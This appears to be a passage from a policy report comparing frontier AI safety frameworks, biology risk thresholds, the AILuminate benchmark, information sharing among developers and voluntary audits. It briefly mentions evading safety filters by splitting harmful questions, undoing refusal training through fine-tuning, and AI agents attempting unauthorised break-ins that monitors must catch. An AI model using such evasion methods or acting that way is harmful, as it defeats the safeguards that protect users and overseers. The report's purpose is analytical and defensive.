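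The Forum acknowledges one specific disagreement in its footnotes. Testers often boost a model before testing it, by fine-tuning it or connecting it to extra software, to find out what a determined user could get from it. Many of the experts wanted companies to publish how they did this. The Forum put the information in tier 2 because there was not enough consensus for tier 1, though it suggested that companies might publish something general, such as the hours spent. Without any such information, a low score is hard to interpret because the testers may not have tried hard to boost the model.

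The Forum does not say who objected. Its general rule is to share information more widely only when confidence is high that this is safe, so unresolved disagreements tend to lead to less disclosure.

### One biology threshold in six wordings

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2025 brief comes closest to defining when a company should act. A model crosses the core threshold if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The Forum calls this "non-expert uplift" and describes it as an emerging consensus.

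The members mostly defined such thresholds by capability. They could have used the amount of training computation, which is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of what a model can do in biology, or a maximum probability of disaster, which measures the danger directly but is very hard to estimate. Some members instead describe an outcome, such as a non-expert making a weapon, and assess how much the model would help bring it about.

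The brief's appendix and notes give each member's wording as of May 2025, condensed here.

| Company | Who receives help | How much help | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone without subject expertise | "Material uplift" | Other public research or tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or technical background | "Significantly assist" | Online resources of 2023 |
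| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | "Significantly assist" | None in the quoted wording |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | "Sufficient" ability to complete complex work | Currently available resources |
| Microsoft | A low-skilled actor | "Significantly lowers the barriers" | None in the quoted wording |
| OpenAI | A novice with a basic technical background | "Meaningful" assistance | Tools of 2021 |

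The choice of baseline can decide how much risk a model appears to add. Suppose 2% of novices could make a certain pathogen with the tools of 2021, 10% could do it with everything else available today, and 12% could do it with a new model. The model adds 10 percentage points against OpenAI's 2021 baseline but only 2 against Amazon's. If rivals keep releasing stronger models, each new model may add little against a baseline of current tools, even as the absolute danger grows. The Forum recognises this problem but also thinks a fixed year may become too inflexible over time, and leaves the choice open.

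It also leaves "significant" undefined. According to the brief, all the thresholds describe the required uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", though Meta's wording in the appendix contains none of these words. Two companies could accept the consensus and still disagree about whether the same model had crossed the threshold.

The Forum advises companies to combine several tests and lists five abilities that would be strong warning signs, such as helping someone acquire materials or doing biological research autonomously. It says nobody yet knows which combination of results is enough evidence. Unlike the Forum's taxonomy of five months earlier, the list has no item for amplification and puts much of "build" under design.

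The Forum says companies should use the threshold mainly to decide whether to assess further or add safeguards, because a novice with good instructions still needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. Crossing the threshold does not commit a company to stopping anything.

### A catalogue of safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), published that July, groups safeguards by what they do:

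- Capability limitation keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model, for example by removing texts on weapons from its training data.
- Behavioural alignment trains the model to refuse harmful requests.
- Detection and intervention uses automated filters and monitoring to catch misuse.
- Access control limits who can use the model or some of its abilities.
- Ecosystem measures help others to defend themselves, as when an AI developer helps DNA-synthesis companies to screen orders.

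A separate scheme classifies safeguards by whether they change the model, the system around it or the wider world. The names vary even within the brief, which uses "detection and intervention" in its definitions and "monitoring and intervention" in its tables.

Symbols in the tables show how established each of the 15 technical safeguards is. Only two, refusal training and automated monitoring of the model's inputs and outputs, appear in every member's safety framework. Another seven, including data filtering and staged release, appear in some frameworks. The remaining six, such as secretly slowing the model down for a suspicious user, are only experimental or proposed.

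The symbols record what companies have written, so they don't show how strictly a company sets the filters it mentions. According to the brief, users can evade filters by splitting a harmful question into parts that look harmless, and fine-tuning can undo refusal training.

The Forum does not recommend a particular combination of techniques, because researchers are still measuring how well each one withstands attack. It also leaves open whether monitoring should replace some refusals, since an attacker who is refused may switch to methods that are harder to detect. One company could therefore refuse a suspicious request while another answers cautiously and monitors the user, and both could cite the brief to support their approach.

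### The information-sharing agreement

Companies need more precise categories when they exchange secrets, because their lawyers have to know what the companies may disclose. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement that all the Forum's members signed in March 2025, after their experts and lawyers had spent a year working out its scope and legal protections. The members had already tried a more limited version, in which the Forum alerted researchers at other firms to jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and to OpenAI's reports on misuse.

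The agreement covers the vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern described earlier. "Threats" here means only attempts to access or manipulate a model without permission, such as a gang trying to steal its weights. If the model could help the gang make a pathogen, that is a capability of concern, even though the biology briefs would call the pathogen itself a "biological threat".

In February 2026, the Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had shared the information covered by their arrangement, including collections of jailbreaks. They had also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum said the exchange had supported members' efforts to make their models safer, but it did not give the number of reports or an example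 of a flaw that a member had fixed as a result.

Those numbers would help show whether members cooperate. Every firm gains from hearing about a jailbreak, but telling rivals about its own weaknesses takes work and may be embarrassing, so a firm might share less than it receives. A count of contributions, even without names, would show whether members were sharing information, though not how useful it was.

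The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published on 12 May, lists nine purposes for which members may use the information they receive. All are limited to safety and security, such as improving safeguards and designing tests. This partly addresses the worry that news of a rival's capabilities could speed up a race. But the brief describes no check on how members use the information, and engineers cannot easily forget a rival model's new ability once they learn of it.

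### Sharing, reporting and responding

The May 2026 brief also separates three activities that the Forum thinks people confuse.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | Within a set period after a qualifying incident | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Who takes part | Companies, researchers and governments | Usually a company notifying an authority | Mainly the affected company's own teams |
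| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing and repairing the damage |

Suppose a company discovers a jailbreak that makes its model answer questions about pathogens. Telling other developers about it is information sharing. If someone uses the jailbreak to cause harm that meets a legal definition, the company may have to report it to an authority. Blocking the user and repairing the filter are incident response.

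The Forum uses the distinction to argue that companies would share less if telling rivals about a weakness automatically created a duty to report it to a regulator. It also warns that broad reporting rules would produce so many reports that officials might miss the serious ones. It concludes that near misses and other minor events should mostly go through voluntary channels.

Both points are plausible, but the argument also suits companies that prefer fewer legal duties. When the Forum published the brief, its channel was open only to its six members, and government participation was still an idea to explore. A regulator would therefore learn of a near miss only if a company chose to mention it.

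### The NIST workshop

Two days later, on 14 May 2026, the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, spoke at a public workshop on managing AI incidents held by NIST, whose officials write US guidelines. The Forum's slides, also titled *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, repeat almost word for word the definitions in the brief, which six companies had prepared. They add that the Forum has no part in mandatory incident reporting.

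NIST officials Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed a separate scheme in their slides, *AI Incident Management*, with two categories of incident. The first is an attack on an AI system, such as stealing the model or corrupting its training data. The second is harm caused by an AI system's misuse or malfunction, as when a model helps a criminal make a bioweapon. This scheme is compatible with the Forum's, which sorts what people do with information about events rather than the events themselves. But the slides do not adopt the Forum's distinction, and NIST planned its next two pieces of work around its own categories.

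If later guidelines do separate sharing from reporting, the Forum may not be the reason, because NIST heard from many organisations and some of the Forum's members also wrote to it individually. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft each told NIST that existing federal definitions of an incident do not fit an AI agent that has permission to act and then causes harm. The definition Raunak and Cihon quoted for attacks on AI would miss such a case because it requires someone to act "without lawful authority", but their malfunction category would cover it.

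The Forum's vocabulary also has many competitors. According to another speaker's slides on NIST's website, roughly 5 organisations are involved in vulnerability databases, 23 in incident reporting and 6 in tracking breaches.

### How AILuminate turns categories into grades

MLCommons, an engineering consortium best known for its tests of computing speed, has taken shared categories further by attaching a test to them. Its AILuminate benchmark measures how often a chatbot gives hazardous answers. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a working group open to anyone, which settled issues such as which hazards to include by consensus. Contributors came from Google, Meta, Nvidia, universities, non-profits and public bodies, a much wider group than the Forum's six members. MLCommons is also a 501(c)(6) organisation, but its board balances academia, small companies and large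 companies.

The benchmark covers 12 hazards in three classes. Physical hazards could cause direct bodily harm, nonphysical hazards could cause psychological, social or economic damage, and contextual hazards depend on the situation. The 12 categories are:

- violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation;
- indiscriminate weapons, and suicide and self-harm;
- intellectual property, privacy and defamation;
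- hate and sexual content;
- specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice.

To turn these categories into a test, the working group first wrote a standard that defines each hazard and explains which answers count as violations. Contributors then assembled prompts for each hazard, such as a request for instructions on making a bomb. The chatbot being tested answers the prompts, and a group of specially trained models judges whether each answer violates the standard, with people checking a small share. MLCommons publishes 12,000 prompts in each language for practice and keeps another 12,000 private for the official test so that developers cannot train their models on them.

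The grade compares the number of violations with those of a reference system. If the reference system gave violating answers to 240 of the 12,000 private prompts, or 2%, the scale would work like this:

| Grade | Rule | Violations in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | More than 720 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times | 361 to 720 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times | 120 to 360 |
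| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times | 12 to 119 |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of all answers | Fewer than 12 |

Buyers can use a relative scale to compare a product with an established one, but every grade except Excellent, which has a fixed standard, depends on the choice of reference. If MLCommons replaced the current reference with one that gave only 120 violating answers, a chatbot that gave 240 would fall from Good to Fair without having changed.

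AILuminate measures how readily a chatbot gives hazardous answers, whereas the Forum's biology threshold concerns how much a model could help an attacker. A highly capable model that refuses almost everything could therefore be graded Excellent and still be over the threshold before safeguards, while a weak model that gives useless advice on weapons could be graded Poor and stay well under it.

The test also uses only single question-and-answer exchanges, so it misses harm that develops over a long conversation. It excludes bias for the same reason. Ghosh and colleagues warn that no grade can guarantee safety.

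The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the benchmark in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI as *AILuminate benchmark v1.0*. The listing makes the test easier to find but does not oblige anyone to use it.

### The limits of self-description

Most of this evidence comes from the bodies that produced the texts. The Forum reports that information sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" but cites no outside check of that claim. Several of the briefs also describe the policies of the firms that fund and run the Forum. Readers can check some of the Forum's claims, such as its account of the thresholds, against public documents, but they cannot check its claims about what happened inside the information exchange.

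The briefs also contain little about disagreement. The Forum describes the participants as experts from member firms, universities or governments, without linking anyone to a position. This anonymity makes a consensus hard to assess, though it may help people speak freely, and some details would be dangerous to publish. The brief would look the same whether five firms wanted to define "significant" and one refused, or all six found the question too difficult.

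Outsiders can examine more of MLCommons's work, since they can read its hazard definitions and try the practice prompts. But MLCommons can also be protective of companies. Its draft benchmark on resistance to jailbreaks, which uses the same hazard categories, tests models with public weights, and MLCommons removes their names from the report.

### Provisional texts

The Forum called three of its four biology briefs "preliminary". A September 2026 copy of its publications list shows no later edition of any of them, 21 months after the first appeared. The firms may be content to leave the difficult parts unsettled, since it is hard to fault a firm under a brief that does not define "significant".

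There is still a good case for provisional texts, because models change quickly and a detailed standard from 2024 might have directed testers towards the wrong dangers. The December 2024 taxonomy deals mainly with language models, and the Forum expected people to need new kinds of test. In July 2025 it named AI agents that use specialised biological software as a problem for future work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief published a year later, warns that this combination may create abilities that tests of either part alone would miss. The brief identifies only "preliminary areas of concern", which is reasonable for a new subject.

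The Forum may also have refined its older guidance in private without publishing new editions. Its members have used the information exchange to write documents on answering dual-use biology questions, and the Forum considers some of that material too sensitive to publish. Outsiders, however, are still relying on the old public editions.

A provisional text is more convincing when its publisher labels the version, states its limits and later replaces it. MLCommons did this with its AILuminate benchmark. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, it set out 13 hazards, had tests for only seven, and warned readers not to use the benchmark to assess safety. Version 0.5 also relied on one automated judge, Meta's Llama Guard, and graded systems against the best small public models, according to AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (April 2024). By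 December 2024, MLCommons had launched version 1.0 with a revised list of 12 hazards, according to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024).

In its May 2026 brief, the Forum argued that the norms now taking shape will be hard to revise once a major incident forces people to decide under pressure. That is a reason to publish rough definitions early, but also to settle what "significant" means before companies have to apply it in a crisis.

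## Comparisons of company documents

The Frontier Model Forum's briefs describe the policies of the companies that fund it. Outside researchers have compared these policies, and those of non-member firms, by counting what they contain, scoring them against fixed criteria or reading them alongside older safety standards. These studies find that the policies have similar parts, but these vary in strength and sometimes in meaning.

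### Counting what the frameworks contain

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has repeated one such comparison as more companies published frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The March 2025 edition added nine companies: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the December edition, covered the same twelve.

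METR checks each policy for nine elements and quotes relevant passages. It does not rate how demanding each passage is.

| Element | Policies that contain it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability, such as oversight by a board or outsiders | 12 |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
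| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full ability | 7 |

Six policies contain all nine elements, while Cohere's contains only four. A missing element can weaken the ones a policy does contain. For example, the Magic and xAI policies set capability thresholds but don't say that the companies intend to bring out a model's full ability in tests, so a model could cross a threshold without the company noticing.

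The policies also cover similar risks. Eleven of the twelve list biological or chemical weapons, ten list cyberattacks, and six list automated AI research, in which a model speeds up the development of its successors. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list manipulation.

Such a count can hide large differences. METR's table lists cyber operations among the risks in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and cybersecurity among those for OpenAI. OpenAI had two cyber thresholds, each with requirements attached. But *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic had not yet decided what its cyber threshold or the accompanying safeguards should be. Anthropic dropped the category in version 3.0, in February 2026.

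OpenAI and Anthropic had different obligations under their own policies for two models from April 2026. In tests on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and started a trusted-access programme. Anterola and colleagues judge that Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold and so required no response. Anthropic could still choose to restrict the model, so the difference in obligations does not establish which model had better protection.

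### Reading the frameworks beside older standards

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a research memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, looked at how the parts of a framework fit together. It compared the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with international risk management standards, including ISO 31000, which applies to any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts it to AI. The comparison went through the stages of risk management in turn, from assigning responsibility to choosing safeguards. The memo describes no formal coding scheme, so its findings rest on the expert judgement of its 23 authors.

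AI companies' safety frameworks increasingly share a high-level structure but often differ in terminology and in how companies carry out each step. Their thresholds are also only weakly linked to risk. Some safety standards define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Aviation standards, for example, limit catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. AI companies mostly define a threshold by describing an ability in words, without saying how likely a disaster becomes once a model has it. A reader therefore cannot tell whether one company's second level is as dangerous as another's, or whether a single company's levels for biology and cybersecurity represent equal risks.

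The memo also shows how shared terms can mislead. In the standards, "risk evaluation" means comparing the results of an analysis with the organisation's criteria and deciding whether to act. AI companies use "model evaluation" for the tests themselves, which are part of the earlier analysis. An auditor who asks for the risk evaluation might therefore receive test scores. Companies also use "red-teaming" both for discovering new risks and for checking whether safeguards work, and a company could do a lot of one while neglecting the other.

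Adopting the older standards' vocabulary wholesale would not solve the problem. Ziosi and colleagues note that these standards are abstract, predate general-purpose AI and change slowly, since ISO reviews its standards every five years. The company frameworks also contain useful measures that the standards mostly lack, such as staged release and early tests that trigger more thorough ones.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria covering how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern the process. They concluded that the commitments were often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept them.

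Weighted criteria can distinguish a firm promise from a loose one, which METR's count cannot do, but the result depends on the weights the researchers chose. The two studies are not fully independent, because Siméon Campos of SaferAI, which produced the scoring study, also co-wrote the Oxford memo.

### A novice and a known weapon

The companies' thresholds look most alike for models that help someone with little training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The table compares three frameworks in the versions that Anterola and colleagues examined in July 2026: OpenAI's from April 2025, Google DeepMind's from September 2025 and Anthropic's from April 2026. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

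| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the level | High | Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production, or CB-1 | CBRN uplift level 1 |
| Who receives help | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | People with a basic technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| Trigger | Meaningful help in creating a known threat | Significant help in obtaining and using a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |
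| Baseline | Tools of 2021 | None in the quoted wording | No generative AI |
| Response | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before release, and security controls during development | Developers should argue convincingly that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Safeguards against misuse and theft, with conditions for halting if they are not ready |

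Anterola and colleagues think companies could agree on a common threshold more easily here than elsewhere, because all three levels describe roughly the same situation. But they call the convergence "only textual", and the table shows why.

OpenAI and Anthropic describe the attacker's skill, while Google DeepMind describes the attacker's resources. Anterola and colleagues infer that Google DeepMind has a similar level of expertise in mind, but skill and resources do not always match. A rich group without scientists is a novice with high resources, and a trained biologist working alone may be an expert with very low resources.

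The triggers also measure different things. OpenAI asks what the model enables a novice to do, and Google asks how much extra harm would result. Anterola and colleagues connect the two with a formula:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

Suppose 20 groups attempt an attack each year, each has a 1% chance of success, and a successful attack injures 1,000 people. The expected harm is 200 injuries a year, and a model that doubles the chance of success adds another 200. If only two groups try, the same model adds 20. The answer to OpenAI's question is the same in both cases, because the model gives each novice the same help, but the answer to Google's could change because it depends on how many people would try.

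The formula could therefore translate one company's threshold into another's, but only with good estimates for each term. Anterola and colleagues tried this for cyberattacks, where they could start from estimates of global losses, but they still described many of their figures as illustrative. For biology, they concluded that there was too little evidence to give a number.

The required responses are harder still to compare. In its framework, OpenAI sets a goal of safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk but gives no number for what counts as sufficient. The critic ailabwatch found it very unclear what level of assurance would meet this standard. Anthropic's policy no longer specifies in advance which test results would show that a model has crossed the threshold. The company makes that judgement in the report it publishes with each model.

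OpenAI has since moved closer to judging each model by argument too. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 November, describes new "safety cases", structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use, and a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use and then to the public. The wording in the table may change, because *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI still used the existing thresholds, however, when it classified its Astra model in *Path to Astra* on 1 September.

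### What happens when firms apply similar words

Companies have reached different conclusions under these thresholds. In May 2025, as a precaution, Anthropic provisionally classified Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and it kept that classification for later models. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High that year, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. Google DeepMind concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached CBRN uplift level 1.

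Gemini may have been less useful to a novice than Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, Google's threshold may be higher, or Anthropic and OpenAI may act on weaker evidence. Readers cannot tell from the frameworks alone which of these explanations hold. Researchers would need to run the same tests on all three models and find out which scores each company counts as crossing its threshold.

In its April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed the lower threshold. The upper threshold covers significant help with novel weapons whose effects could far exceed those of COVID-19. Anthropic wrote that many existing models already gave "significant help" of this kind if the wording was read literally, but it rejected that reading because it did not match the risk the company had in mind. It said it would probably revise the wording.

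Comparing the wording of company documents has limited value because firms may interpret the same wording differently. If Anthropic applies a threshold according to its intent and another firm applies the same threshold literally, they could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

A promise in a framework also does not show that a company has carried it out. METR found that eleven of twelve policies included protection of model weights, but an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study which found that, of their earlier voluntary commitments, companies had done least to fulfil those on weight security.

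### American and Chinese commitments

The Chinese AI Safety Commitments of December 2024 raise the same problems in a different language and political system. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, announced them. Singer found that they resemble the Seoul commitments on red-teaming and transparency, and that both texts promise internal structures for security and call for research on risks and for using AI on global problems.

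Singer suggests that the Chinese text has less on red lines because the government may have seen them as too restrictive while it was promoting AI to strengthen the economy and trying to reassure firms after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. This is plausible, but he offers it as an interpretation and cites no drafts of the text or interviews with the people who wrote it.

Singer also sees a wider pattern, in which China launches a domestic version of an idea before joining an international one. China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first international AI safety summit in November 2023. A domestic text gives the idea a Chinese origin and makes it more legitimate at home. On this account, the differences in wording partly reflect the audience and may exaggerate the difference in substance.

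### A larger comparison of the two countries

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared many more documents in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They collected 44 texts, 30 from China and 14 from the United States, in April 2024, before the Seoul summit. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read each text line by line and extracted 430 passages. They labelled the passages with an adapted version of AGORA, a scheme that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology designed for sorting AI policy documents.

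Two authors then independently graded the overlap on each topic and settled their disagreements by discussion. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material showed agreement, "moderate" that the countries partly agreed but had clear differences, and "weak" that most evidence pointed to different understandings or priorities.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing different groups together |
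| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; systems that people cannot interpret; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing and registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

The countries agreed more about risks than about remedies. For example, both worried that users know too little about AI systems, but their remedies overlapped only weakly on disclosing information. Singer found that companies in both countries promise transparency. This is compatible with the weak overlap because he compared voluntary commitments, while Siddiqui and colleagues included regulations, standards and draft laws.

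Documents that overlap moderately can still differ in what their tests measure. American documents assess the risk of chemical and biological weapons by how much help a model adds beyond the internet. CAICT's model tests grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography as illegal content. A chatbot would fail a test for banned content if it repeated a widely published recipe for a toxic chemical, even though the recipe would give an attacker little extra help. It might pass the same test while helping the attacker far more by solving a series of innocent-looking laboratory problems.

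The researchers found little or nothing to compare on a few subjects. American companies worried about AI that could persuade people on a large scale, but Chinese documents gave this limited recognition as a dangerous capability. The US government feared that federal data could help people develop weapons, and the Chinese sample contained no equivalent concern. Some Chinese documents put more pressure on companies to be responsible to their users, a theme largely missing from American texts on new forms of governance.

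The sample is a weak basis for comparing companies. Only 3 of the 14 American documents came from companies, and those 3 contained 22 of the 189 American passages. The executive branch supplied 161, or 85%. Companies supplied nearly half of the Chinese passages, so some of the apparent national differences could be differences between governments and companies.

The sample is also dated, because much of its American material came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration later rescinded. The researchers did not publish how often the two graders agreed before discussion, so readers cannot judge how reliable the distinction between "moderate" and "weak" is.

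### Why company texts might grow alike

Regular meetings may have made companies' documents more alike, but several other causes could produce the same result.

Copying is the best-documented reason for similarities between companies' safety policies. METR dates the idea of a frontier safety policy to its own work in 2023 and the first such policy to September of that year. In December, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* credited other organisations with publishing "Responsible Scaling Policies", Anthropic's name for its framework, and encouraged others to adopt similar approaches. According to the news article *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, Anthropic has since claimed that OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced comparable policies within months of its own, and that some developers adopted similar filters for biological risks. The claim makes Anthropic look good,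 but the order of publication supports it.

Companies can also copy from documents published in other countries. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Tencent had cited American model evaluations in a white paper on AI governance, so a Chinese firm can learn the vocabulary without attending a meeting. Direct contact does not guarantee agreement. Singer reports that the creators of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, but Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign there.

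Employees can carry ideas between companies when they change jobs. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and Amanda Askell, first author of the 2019 paper on cooperation between AI developers, also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Two frameworks might use the same phrase because the same person, or former colleagues, wrote both. Researchers comparing the texts cannot detect this without knowing who drafted them.

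Companies can also converge through shared advisers. METR advises developers on their safety policies and has evaluated models in partnership with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it helped spread the practices that its *Common Elements* reports count. Two companies could therefore adopt the same practice by taking the same advice separately. This doesn't make the counts wrong, since readers can check the quoted passages.

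Governments can also ask companies for similar documents. METR's comparison grew from three policies to twelve within a year of the Seoul summit, where companies had promised to publish them. OpenAI presented its first framework as one way to meet its White House commitments of July 2023. In these cases the companies attended talks, but a government convened the talks and set the task.

### How law produces similar documents

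Law has become a stronger influence since then. Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk based on what models can do, including at least one level beyond the model's current ability. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk.

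These rules postdate most of the frameworks. The EU published its code in July 2025 and California enacted its law that September. By then, METR had counted twelve policies. Companies may have written some of them because they expected legislation, but the final rules cannot have prompted their first publication. Law better explains later revisions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

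SB 53 may make company documents more alike in the topics they cover than in the decisions they contain. Anterola and colleagues note that the law penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework but sets no shared minimum. Two companies can therefore both comply while choosing very different thresholds.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with the Californian and European rules, and kept its Preparedness Framework for its own decisions. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. A researcher who compared only the legal document with those of OpenAI's rivals could find that the industry agreed on a definition that OpenAI does not use in all its work.

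Anthropic argues that its voluntary policy and others like it contributed to SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and parts of the EU code. If so, a practice could spread from one company to its rivals, then into law, and then into every company's next policy revision. Whether later similarities between policies still count as soft convergence would then depend on which parts the law requires.

### Looking for an effect of membership

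If the Frontier Model Forum has made its members more alike, their policies should resemble one another more than outsiders' policies do. As a rough check, METR's table shows that the policies of the Forum's six members contained an average of 8.8 of the nine elements in December 2025, compared with 6.0 for the six companies outside it.

The gap is large, but METR first drew its list of elements from the policies of three members, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so those three were bound to score well. The other members, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, still average 8.7 of the nine elements. They are also large companies with many lawyers and safety staff, and the Forum admits only firms that disclose their guidelines for managing risk. Companies with fuller policies may therefore have been more likely to join. G42, which is not a member, had all nine elements.

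A better test would compare each company's policy before and after it joined the Forum, alongside the policies of similar firms that never joined. It would also look for phrases that first appeared in a Forum draft and later spread to members. The public documents give only hints of such influence. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI thanked "industry peers" for contributing to the 2025 version, without naming them or saying what they had changed.

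## Voluntary assurance for AI firms

Since 2025, AI companies have made several voluntary efforts to let others check whether they keep their safety promises. They have tested each other's models, signed an accord that calls for outside auditors, planned a body to certify those auditors, and agreed to let a few outside researchers work inside OpenAI. Each effort lacks at least one step needed to verify a company's claims.

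### From a shared term to a checked claim

Suppose several companies promise to monitor their AI agents for attempts to break into other people's computers. A customer who wants to rely on that promise needs answers to six questions.

| Step | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What do the words mean? | A break-in is any access to a system that the agent's task did not include |
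| Requirement | What must the company achieve? | The monitor catches at least 95% of attempts |
| Test method | How does anyone measure that? | 200 staged attempts, hidden among ordinary tasks |
| Assessor | Who does the measuring? | A laboratory that the company does not own |
| Accreditation | Who checks the assessor? | A body that inspects laboratories and can withdraw its approval |
| Consequence | What happens after a failure? | The agent stays offline until it passes a new test |

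If the companies define a break-in differently, as OpenAI and Meta once did with "High", identical certificates could represent very different levels of protection. If they agree on a definition but set no pass mark, the assessor can report a catch rate but cannot say whether it is good enough. A company can also publish a bad result and carry on as before if failing has no consequences.

The size of the test matters too. A monitor that catches 90% of attempts should fail the 95% requirement, but it would pass by luck about 39% of the time with 20 staged attempts and less than 1% of the time with 200. An assessor who has only a few days may be limited to a small test, and so may have to certify a company on very weak evidence.

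In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI explains that an agent's performance depends on its "harness", the software that gives a model tools and helps it keep track of long tasks. An assessor who uses a poor harness may conclude that a model cannot do something it could easily do in a customer's product. OpenAI wants evaluation reports to specify which claim a test supports and how the assessor set up the test.

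The assessor also has to keep the test questions secret. MLCommons has private prompts for AILuminate and keeps reserve sets to replace old prompts, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a review by an academic research group. The review also quotes three Google DeepMind researchers on an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The researchers expect this to be most useful for cybersecurity tests and for tests by governments, whose questions may be sensitive.

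More ordinary AI products already have some of the later steps. In October 2026 the UK's national standards body, the British Standards Institution (BSI), launched three assessment schemes, as Biometric Update reported in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. One checks a company's risk management for a particular product against a NIST framework and ISO/IEC 23894, and companies that pass receive a certificate. Another covers high-risk biometric systems, such as those that identify people remotely. Under EU law, BSI cannot issue the formal certification for these systems until it is designated a "notified body", and from December 2027 some high-risk systems will need an outside assessment before they can be sold.

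Frontier developers have nothing comparable, and they can use the word "audit" to mean almost anything. Miles Brundage, a co-author of the 2019 paper on cooperation between AI developers and a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched an auditing institute called AVERI in January 2026. According to MINT, AVERI's founding framework had 47 co-authors and defined four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checking that should still work if the company tries to deceive the auditor. If companies had to name the level, readers could tell a short audit from continuous checking.

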